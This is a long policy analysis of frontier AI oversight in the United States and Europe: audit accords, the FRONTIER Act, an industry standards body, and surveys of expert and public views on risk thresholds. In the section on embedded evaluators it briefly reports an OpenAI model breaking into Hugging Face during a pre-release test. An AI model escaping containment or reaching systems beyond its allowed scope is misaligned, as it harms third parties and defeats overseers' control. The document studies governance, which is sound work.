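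The accord also leaves open who can be an auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so one who reports too many faults might lose a client. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), sees a parallel in laws that California passed in October to create a validation process for AI auditors. A state could therefore end up deciding who is qualified to do the audits promised in a federal accord.

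People with the right expertise are scarce, and many have worked with the companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, lists Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar among its 13 authors. He is Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His role does not make the report wrong. Excluding everyone with industry ties would leave few people able to do the work.

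The accord does not require companies to publish the audits or to take any particular action if the result is bad. The board committee is meant to see that managers fix the problem, but it does not have to delay a release or tell a regulator. Even a published report can leave out a lot, as when Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from METR's review of the company. An unpublished audit could still help a board that wanted to act, but it could not show outsiders whether the board had acted.

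### The FRONTIER Act adds a judgement of adequacy

A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require some AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and an outside auditor would check each year whether they had. This would apply to companies that train models above 10^26 operations and that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

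Unlike the accord, the bill includes a test for acceptable safeguards. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. This cost-benefit test sets no upper limit on risk, and the hypothetical company in the previous section could pass it easily.

The result would depend on what the verifier counts as a benefit. One verifier might compare all $30 billion of the company's yearly revenue with the $1.42 billion cost of the expected deaths. Another might count only the $1 billion of value that customers could not get from a competitor's model, and the company would fail. Applicants for a licence would have to submit the metrics and methods they plan to use, so officials could require consistent accounting, but the statutory test does not specify which benefits to count.

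Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their testing methods, whereas a fixed method would soon be out of date. The risk is that companies will choose the most lenient verifier. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

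Revocation works best when failures are visible. If ten companies each ran at the hypothetical company's break-even risk of 1 in 470 a year for ten years, the chance that none of them caused a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/470)^100, or about 81%. A verifier that approved them all would then probably look as competent as a strict one. The bill's requirement to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours would help, because near misses are more common than catastrophes and officials could compare them with a verifier's reports.

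The bill would also require a company to publish a summary of its yearly audit, and a copy with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The company could redact trade secrets or security information, but it would have to justify the redactions and give the Commerce Department the full text. It could pay its auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result.

A company that broke its own framework could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. A full year at the maximum would total $365 million, about 1.2% of the hypothetical company's revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. The company could avoid a breach by loosening its framework, as long as it published a justification within 30 days. Federal minimum requirements would limit how much it could loosen the framework.

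The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Fathom otherwise supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps before a risk reaches that point. OpenAI has endorsed the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

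The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Even without delays, they might not have to hire one until a year and a half after the bill became law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as referred to House committees on 23 July 2026.

### A standards authority run by the companies

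Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The idea comes from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by the industry. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on the body. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

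The authority could therefore supply much of what the accord leaves out. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese finance site's summary of the press reports, adds that it would turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into practical standards. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, as a centre in the Commerce Department now does.

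Unlike FINRA, the labs' authority would operate without government oversight, and nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Congress gave bodies like FINRA their role by law, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees them, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business. A developer that disliked a ruling by the labs' authority could presumably leave and go on selling its models.

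The companies wanted federal involvement at first, but Stan reports that their plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Officials may yet return to it. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and one of the force's four leaders, may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation. The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after the announcement, around the time of the accord's January deadlines.

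A standards body made up of competitors also raises antitrust questions. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Safety standards written by competitors are often legal, but a rule requiring expensive tests can both protect the public and keep out smaller rivals. Government supervision would make such a rule easier to defend, because an official with no stake in the market would have reviewed it.

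### Evaluators inside the companies, and the case for liability

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training, while an annual auditor mostly sees records. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test, before release. Embedded evaluators would have had a better chance of noticing the weak containment beforehand, or at least of making an independent record of what happened.

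Examiners inside the companies would depend on their hosts for access, and might come to share their colleagues' view of what is normal. Close access would not give them a limit to apply. A November 2026 proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, combines such examiners with a scale of hazard levels. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define the levels and the safeguards for each, much as they do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

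The proposal gives agencies six months to publish the scale and test it against real incidents, which is optimistic because evaluators still disagree about whether a given test result shows a dangerous capability. Biologists, by contrast, can class a germ by how it spreads and how often it kills. A public scale would at least ensure that two companies with identical models faced the same requirements, which neither the accord nor the EU's Code of Practice does.

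| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, with shared standards to come | An auditor the company hires | The board committee oversees repairs |
| Planned standards authority | The authority, which the companies would create | Auditors it certifies, and possibly its own staff | Not announced |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The company, subject to federal minimum requirements | An auditor the company hires | Penalties of up to $1 million a day |
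| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Congress, through the test of benefits against risks | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Recommended corrections, and loss of licence for a verifier that missed the fault |
| November 2026 framework | Federal agencies | Independent examiners inside the company | Penalties for hiding known risks |

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both signed the accord, though they think markets and legal liability are enough to keep companies careful. Huang also called other executives' warnings irresponsible and said the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

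Liability doesn't require anyone to agree on a test in advance, and it gives a company that knows its own weaknesses a reason to fix them before somebody sues. It suits harms that are common enough for insurers to price, such as robotaxi crashes. It works much less well for catastrophes, because the owners can lose only what the company is worth, which in the hypothetical case was about a fiftieth of the harm. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm. According to the November proposal, legal protections written for makers of military equipment can also shield AI companies when their models fail.

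### A government test that the developer did not set

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended after a US export-control directive, although the company had judged the model fit to release. The two decisions rested on different criteria. Under its policy, Anthropic assesses what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. Export controls generally restrict who may obtain a technology and in which countries, so a government may not want certain foreign users to have a model even if its safeguards are excellent.

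An auditor under the accord would not have detected this conflict. The auditor could have correctly reported that Anthropic's controls were operating as intended, but that would not have affected whether the directive applied. A private standard does not replace a government's judgement, especially on national security, and a company can follow its framework perfectly and still have to withdraw a product.

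Companies may also struggle to find out the government's criteria. The same month, Trump's Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls the resulting framework "secretive". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this.

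Secrecy is partly justified, since a published list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA might help an attacker. But companies cannot design models to meet rules they have not seen, and auditors cannot check compliance with them. The larger developers, who attended the White House meeting on the framework in August, can more easily learn what officials want. Publishing an outline of the criteria, without the sensitive test details, would reduce that advantage.

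### Harms that a catastrophe test leaves out

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, argued in a September 2026 paper that safety tests focused on catastrophe miss civil rights harms. Human rights writers make a similar argument, and these critics also warn that the leading companies may write the rules.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If a hiring system wrongly rejected 30,000 women and each lost $50,000 in pay, the total loss would be $1.5 billion, but it would come from 30,000 separate decisions and involve none of the listed events. An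 auditor applying the bill's definition would have no reason to record it. Amsterdam's Smart Check, whatever its bias, would also have fallen far short of the definition.

A narrow definition can be reasonable. Auditors who had to look for every harm would probably look for each less carefully, and testing for help with biological weapons takes different skills from measuring error rates between groups. The critics' point is stronger where a safety law replaces other protections, because a law that covered only catastrophes while blocking state rules on other harms could leave people with less protection than before. The June 2026 draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports objections from labour unions and consumer advocates.

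Concern about who writes the rules extends beyond civil society. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but says the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Both Gomez, as a smaller competitor, and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in the dispute.

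The companies' main reply is that the work needs their money and knowledge. Hassabis wrote that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for computing. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also repeated their calls for tighter outside rules, and Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, notes that they pointed to their own decisions to hold back models. The companies could add that discrimination is already illegal, so a hiring system that rejects women does not need a new frontier standard.

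The argument about money is right about cost, but that doesn't mean whoever pays should also decide. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of a federal register but have no vote on its rules. Existing discrimination law is a better answer, although it depends on somebody noticing the pattern. Each rejected applicant would see only their own rejection, whereas an auditor with access to the system's records could compare the groups.

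Some companies have accepted broader language elsewhere. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of King Charles III's Dumfries House Principles. The principles call for AI that serves human dignity and state that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which would include harm to a rejected job applicant. However, The National reports that their backers did not intend them to shape regulation, and no auditor is due to check compliance.

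### Europe's committees and the word "acceptable"

European law covers more of the harms that concern the critics. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets public benefits, and these rules cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Providers must reduce those risks until they judge the residual risk "to be acceptable", a term the Act does not define. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to fill in the detail, and a provider that follows the finished standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties.

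Experts nominated through national standards bodies draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Many of them work for technology companies or consultancies, because the work is slow and technical and employers usually have to pay for it. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part, but they have fewer people to send. The European process therefore has some of the same imbalance as the labs' planned authority, though national bodies can comment and vote on drafts, and the European Commission must accept a standard before it has legal effect. A committee of engineers is also poorly suited to deciding how much discrimination is tolerable, but a standard can tell a provider how to look for hazards and record its reasoning while leaving the limit to the provider.

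The standards were not ready in time. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European providers have a legal definition of high risk but no enforceable test of whether their systems meet the requirements. Even afterwards, most providers of systems such as hiring software can assess themselves, without the outside auditor that the six American companies have promised to hire.

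## A survey of 166 experts on AI thresholds, and one of policy roles

Committees in Europe and companies in the United States are writing AI standards, but outsiders seldom learn where the drafters disagree. In autumn 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society about 98 statements on thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers.

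The researchers invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished the survey. Respondents scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), so an average of 1 means they "somewhat agreed" overall.

### Agreement on who should check

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46).

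Respondents firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), even as a temporary arrangement until governments take over (−1.03). They also leaned against governments doing it alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were neutral on having governments set outer bounds and companies set their own thresholds within them (−0.03). The FRONTIER Act, with its federal minimum requirements for company frameworks, roughly follows this last model.

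Respondents preferred accredited verifiers. Verification by accredited third parties scored 1.28, while a statement that also allowed unaccredited auditors scored 0.46. The White House accord does not require accreditation.

Respondents were most divided on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which the EU's AI Act relies on. They agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20). They agreed only weakly with using it to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (0.68), and were close to neutral on whether any threshold should be defined by compute (0.28).

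### No agreed way to set the limit

None of the 98 statements proposed a level of acceptable risk. The closest were about how to justify a risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61, and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. These scores are almost equal, although cost-benefit analysis and limits from other industries can lead to opposite decisions about the same risk. Respondents also agreed that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82).

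Some scores also depend on how the question was worded. Respondents agreed that there should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable in between (0.90). Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses this scheme. But respondents were neutral on average (0.02) about a statement proposing "two tiers of risk thresholds", one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks. They may have wanted more than two tiers (0.50) or separate limits for different kinds of harm (1.22). Even so, agreement was so much lower when one statement combined the two thresholds that small differences between scores mean little.

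Schuett and colleagues concede that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it never asked whether they are. Survey respondents also tend to agree with the statements they are shown. The order of the scores is therefore more informative than how high they are.

Respondents in 2024 agreed fairly strongly (0.83) that a company should pause development and deployment if its model crosses a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's policy included such a promise at the time, but the company dropped it in February 2026. Agreement was stronger for red lines (1.27), which the survey defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. One example, from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, is the ability to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. OpenAI's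 Critical level for cybersecurity describes a similar ability, but OpenAI treats it as a capability threshold, which allowed the company to release GPT-6 Astra with safeguards.

### Where the private sector differed

Schuett and colleagues compared respondents from the private sector with everyone else and listed five statements on which the averages differed clearly.

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
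|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 | −0.96 | −1.48 to −0.43 |
| Set separate thresholds for models whose weights are broadly available | −0.42 | 0.52 | −0.93 | −1.45 to −0.40 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 | −0.83 | −1.35 to −0.31 |
| The limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.45 | −0.79 | −1.28 to −0.29 |
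| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 | −0.78 | −1.20 to −0.36 |

The published interval for the first gap begins at −0.148, which is almost certainly a misprint for −1.48, because the interval would otherwise not contain the gap.

Private-sector respondents were closer to neutral than to opposition on most of these statements. They too agreed that companies should notify a public body, though less strongly than other respondents. They were also less worried about the limitations of existing tests, which companies mostly run themselves.

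The published sector shares fit the 116 people who finished the survey, so the private sector's 21.6% share would be only 25 people. The averages in the table suggest a slightly smaller number. The private-sector averages are all whole multiples of 1/12 and everyone else's are whole multiples of 1/33, so the comparison can include at most 24 people from companies and 66 others. With 24 people, the private sector's average of −0.08 on the last statement is a total score of −2, so it would have been exactly neutral if two of them had each answered one step higher.

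Some of the gaps could also be due to chance. With 98 comparisons at the 95% level, about five intervals would exclude zero even if the two groups held identical views. Schuett and colleagues list five gaps but do not report how many of the 98 intervals excluded zero.

The five listed gaps are too large to dismiss in this way, though. Half the width of a 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors. For the statement about notifying a public body, this gives:

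standard error ≈ 0.52 / 1.96 ≈ 0.27

gap / standard error ≈ 0.83 / 0.27 ≈ 3.1

All five gaps are between 3.1 and 3.6 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only two to four of every thousand comparisons, so 98 comparisons should produce fewer than one. However, the same 24 people answered every statement, so if they were an unusual group, that would affect several gaps at once. When many gaps are estimated, the largest also tend to be overestimates.

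A more serious problem is who the 24 were. Of the 166 participants, 54 agreed to be named, including people from Microsoft, Google, IBM and the consultancy PwC. None gave OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta as an employer, although the anonymous participants may include some of their employees. "Private sector" therefore does not mean frontier developers. A consultancy that sells risk assessments might welcome a rule that a developer would resist.

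The comparison also merges government officials, academics and civil society into one group, so it cannot show whether officials and campaigners disagree. Funders had no separate category. A foundation's staff might have ticked "civil society", an aid agency's "public sector" and an investor "private sector". The published figures therefore do not give separate results for governments, funders, civil society or developers.

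Self-interest is one explanation for the gaps, since companies would bear the burden of extra scrutiny and notification, and technical knowledge is another. Many people outside companies also distrust compute as a measure, because a developer can build a capable model with less of it. In a public consultation that the OECD ran alongside the survey, 25 of the 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. The participants included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also took the expert survey, so they were not typical members of the public. Technical knowledge explains the gap on existing tests less well, because people who know the tests best should also know their faults.

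Private-sector respondents probably shared the survey's strongest views. Most apparently did not want companies to set thresholds alone. The overall average on that item was −1.43. If the five listed gaps are the largest, as the ranking implies, the gap on this item was below about 0.8, and the private-sector average would then have been about −0.8 or lower.

### What later studies add

Respondents answered the survey in September and October 2024, before the EU published its Code of Practice and before any company had placed a model at its highest risk level. Later studies support some of the survey's findings, but none of those described here was designed to repeat the comparison between companies and everyone else.

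National security specialists have since given numerical answers to the question the 2024 survey left out. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked more than 100 specialists how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. A majority put the risk at or above their own limit. Each specialist supplied both numbers, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, supported the survey, so the result shows unease rather than a measured breach of a standard. The specialists also agreed that the government lacks independent capacity to test AI systems. This fits the 2024 respondents' wish for outside verification, although a survey of one profession cannot show how governments and companies differ.

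In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also asked the 272 AI experts who estimated the chances of catastrophe to judge who should deal with each of the 24 kinds of risk. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations). They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable.

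This does not necessarily contradict the earlier survey, whose respondents did not want companies to set thresholds alone, because responsibility for reducing a risk differs from authority to decide how much of it is tolerable. The 2024 respondents were divided on whether companies should have the main responsibility for finding adequate safeguards (0.48). Saeri and colleagues also used three rounds in which experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their scores, which tends to narrow disagreement, whereas the 2024 survey recorded each person's answer once.

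The demand for verification remains largely unmet. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that companies' published capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare companies or tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. They propose common thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons based on expected harm, roughly the approach that private-sector respondents were reluctant to endorse in 2024. They do not find expected harm a practical basis for every threshold, and for the automation of AI research they use the observed rate of AI progress instead.

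"The private sector" has also become harder to treat as one group. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI disagree with those of Meta and Nvidia about how much outside control the industry needs, so an average of the four men's views would not represent any of their positions.

### How policy roles shape ideas of success

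*Whose Success Counts?* (Andrews, 2026), a survey of 121 people who work on public policy, offers evidence that people's jobs influence what they count as success. The survey is not about AI, and all the respondents had taken executive courses taught by Matt Andrews of the Harvard Kennedy School, who ran it.

Andrews approached 50 people in each of four roles. Designers plan a policy, political authorisers are politicians in government who approve and sponsor it, implementers deliver it on the ground, and civic advocates represent the people it affects. Replies came from 36 designers, 26 authorisers, 37 implementers and 22 advocates. He gave them 30 criteria for a successful policy and asked how often they would personally consider each one, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

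| Criterion | Designers | Political authorisers | Implementers | Civic advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy achieves its stated goals | 4.63 | 4.15 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| It improves its political sponsors' reputation | 3.30 | 4.25 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Its processes are flexible enough to adapt | 3.10 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| People see the process and distribution as fair | 3.35 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
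| It has a positive net effect on society | 3.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| People see the work as legal and free of corruption | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.30 | 4.05 |

The differences match what each job requires. Politicians think most about reputation, which they need to stay in office, and implementers want room to adapt because they face the practical problems. Every designer said they often or always considered whether a policy had met its goals.

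Andrews also measured what share of the criteria each role took seriously. A criterion counted fully if most of the group considered it often or always and its average rating was at least 4. It counted half if most did but the average was lower. Designers covered 28% of the criteria, authorisers 40%, advocates 43% and implementers 60%.

These percentages exaggerate the difference because they depend on a cut-off, and four of the implementers' 14 full-weight criteria averaged exactly 4.00. The plain average of all 30 scores is about 3.5 for designers, 3.6 for authorisers and for advocates, and 3.8 for implementers. The roles differ more in which criteria they emphasise than in how many they consider.

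The data are also older than the 2026 date suggests. Andrews (2022), in *Public policy actors view success differently, and it matters*, published identical scores from the same numbers of respondents. The earlier paper also reports that two criteria ranked among the top five for all four roles: the policy achieves its goals, and nobody sees it as illegal or corrupt.

Andrews doubts that agreeing on goals is a good solution. He thinks it can lead to "successful failure", in which a policy meets its short-term targets but has no lasting benefit. A funder and a developer who agreed to judge AI Consult only by errors in clinical notes would run this risk.

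### How far the two surveys can be combined

Disputes over AI systems partly fit Andrews's pattern. In Amsterdam, the manager of the Smart Check pilot judged it against its targets, as designers do in Andrews's account. The alderman, a political authoriser, worried about criticism in the council, and the Participation Council, like an advocate, raised objections about rights. The clinical officers in Nairobi, who were implementers, had practical complaints about AI Consult.

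It is easy to pick examples like these in hindsight, and others do not fit the pattern. Amodei and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop frontier models, but they disagree about outside checks. Amsterdam's advisers had similar jobs, but they also split over whether to continue with Smart Check. People's positions seem to influence their criteria but not determine them.

Neither survey can show that people's jobs shape their views. People who already care about fairness may be more likely to become advocates, and people who already distrust regulators may be more likely to work for companies. Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying the same people before and after they change jobs. Andrews's respondents may have learned similar ideas about policy on his courses, which could make the roles look more alike than they are. But he chose people he knew to be clear examples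 of each role, which could make the roles look more different than they are.

Andrews asked which measures people consider, while Schuett and colleagues asked how thresholds should be set and checked. Neither survey asked what result would be good enough, so combining them cannot produce an acceptance criterion for any group. An official and a developer could both care about false alarms and both want an outside auditor, yet disagree about whether the tolerable false alarm rate is 5% or 20%.

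Neither survey included funders. Andrews mentions finance providers as a group that future work could include, and the only related score in his survey measures how often other groups consider funders' support. It ranges from 3.20 among advocates and authorisers to 4.00 among designers. The best evidence of what funders want from AI still comes from what they pay for, such as the Gates Foundation's trial of AI Consult. Both surveys recorded only respondents' own views, not what they believed the other groups wanted.

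## Do the groups misread one another? What surveys can show

Two groups may argue about an AI system because they want different things, or because each is wrong about what the other wants. In Amsterdam, the manager of the Smart Check pilot and a member of the Participation Council gave different explanations for the council's opposition, and nobody tested which was right. Social scientists call a belief about what other people believe or want a second-order belief. A survey can check such beliefs by asking each group what the other believes or wants and comparing the responses with the other group's own answers.

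### Measuring a misreading

To measure a misreading, researchers ask group A for its own view, ask group B to predict that view, and subtract group A's answer from group B's prediction. If group B also gives its own view, researchers can compare the actual gap between the groups with the gap group B expects.

Suppose researchers ask health officials and developers in a survey what share of a clinical assistant's advice could be harmful before they would withdraw the tool. The answers below are invented.

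| | Health officials | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Own limit | 4% | 5% |
| Prediction of the other group's limit | 15% | 1% |
| Gap the group imagines | 11 points | 4 points |
| Real gap | 1 point | 1 point |
| Size of the misreading | 10 points | 3 points |

For the officials, the calculation is:

misreading = predicted view − actual view = 15 − 5 = 10 points

Subtracting the real gap from the imagined one (11 − 1) also gives 10. Officials who expect developers to tolerate 15% might demand an outside audit of every release, and developers who expect a limit of 1% might see no point in negotiating, even though both groups could probably accept 4% or 5%.

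Other results would call for different responses. If developers would tolerate 15% and the officials predicted 15%, the groups would disagree without misreading each other, and telling them more about each other's views would not help. If developers would tolerate 15% but the officials predicted 5%, the misreading would hide the conflict until a tool that gave harmful advice 10% of the time reached the clinics.

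The subtraction works only if both groups answer the same question and the people surveyed in group A are typical of it. A group can also be split in a way its average doesn't show. If the average limit is 5%, half the group might allow 1% and the other half 9%.

### Where experts and the public differ

Most surveys of opinion about AI measure only the real gap between groups' views. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The surveys ran between August and October 2024, and the experts were chosen from people who had written or presented work for 21 AI conferences.

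| View | US adults | AI experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% | 39 points |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% | 52 points |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% | 25 points |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | None |
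| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% | 2 points |
| Worry more about too little government regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% | About 4 points |

The groups differed widely on what AI will bring, but little on regulation and several of the harms. Most of the experts in this survey did not want governments to keep out of AI, so a member of the public who assumed they did would be wrong.

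Pew did not weight the experts' answers because no reliable figures exist for the make-up of the whole profession, so the results describe only those who replied. Too few worked for governments or nonprofits for Pew to report those groups separately. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

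The public's mood has barely changed since. In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed another 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned, according to *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026).

Groups can also judge AI differently because they weigh the same risk differently. Researchers in Germany asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 scenarios, from medical diagnosis to warfare, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts expected less risk and more benefit. In judging overall value, the public also gave risk about half the weight of benefit, while the experts gave it about a third. In simplified form:

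value = benefit − (weight × risk)

By this formula, the public would approve of a scenario if its risk score was less than twice its benefit score, and experts would approve if it was less than three times the benefit score. For a scenario that scored 2 for benefit and 5 for risk, the public's overall score would be 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the experts' would be 2 − 1.7 = +0.3. Two groups could therefore agree on the facts about an AI system, understand each other's views, and still reach opposite decisions.

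*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares some answers from a survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world, conducted in June and July 2024, with British public surveys from 2023. The British team expected large differences between the two groups over risk but found few. Both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more on benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public.

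The comparison is loose because one sample is global and the other is national and was surveyed a year earlier. Only about 5% of the people invited finished the survey, and 77% of the final sample worked at universities or research organisations, so the results are weak evidence about developers.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement in the United States. Registered voters thought large-scale harms from AI were significantly more likely than experts did, but both groups considered civilisational collapse less likely and much more damaging than economic or ethical harms.

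### Two surveys, two pictures of researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3.4% named existential risk. The team took this as a sign that media and policy debates give that risk too much prominence. Their survey counted some related answers separately, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these total at most 12%, because one answer could fall into several categories.

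An earlier survey by the research organisation AI Impacts gives a very different impression. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which asked 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 about the long-term effects of advanced AI. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

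The two results are compatible. A researcher might put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry most about disinformation, which is already doing harm. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, which they say hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risk. Their own question was also limited, because it recorded only each person's main worry. A campaigner who had read only the 2023 survey and an official who had read only the 2024 one would probably make very different predictions about what AI researchers think.

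### What researchers believe about other people's fears

Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of their respondents how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research". Of these, 54.7% answered "almost entirely" (10.7%) or "to a large extent" (44%), and 16% answered "not much" or "hardly at all".

This is a second-order belief, but the survey could not show whether it was correct. The researchers judged why people worry, but were not asked to predict how many people worry or what they worry about. The word "people" in the question could also include politicians or other researchers as well as the public.

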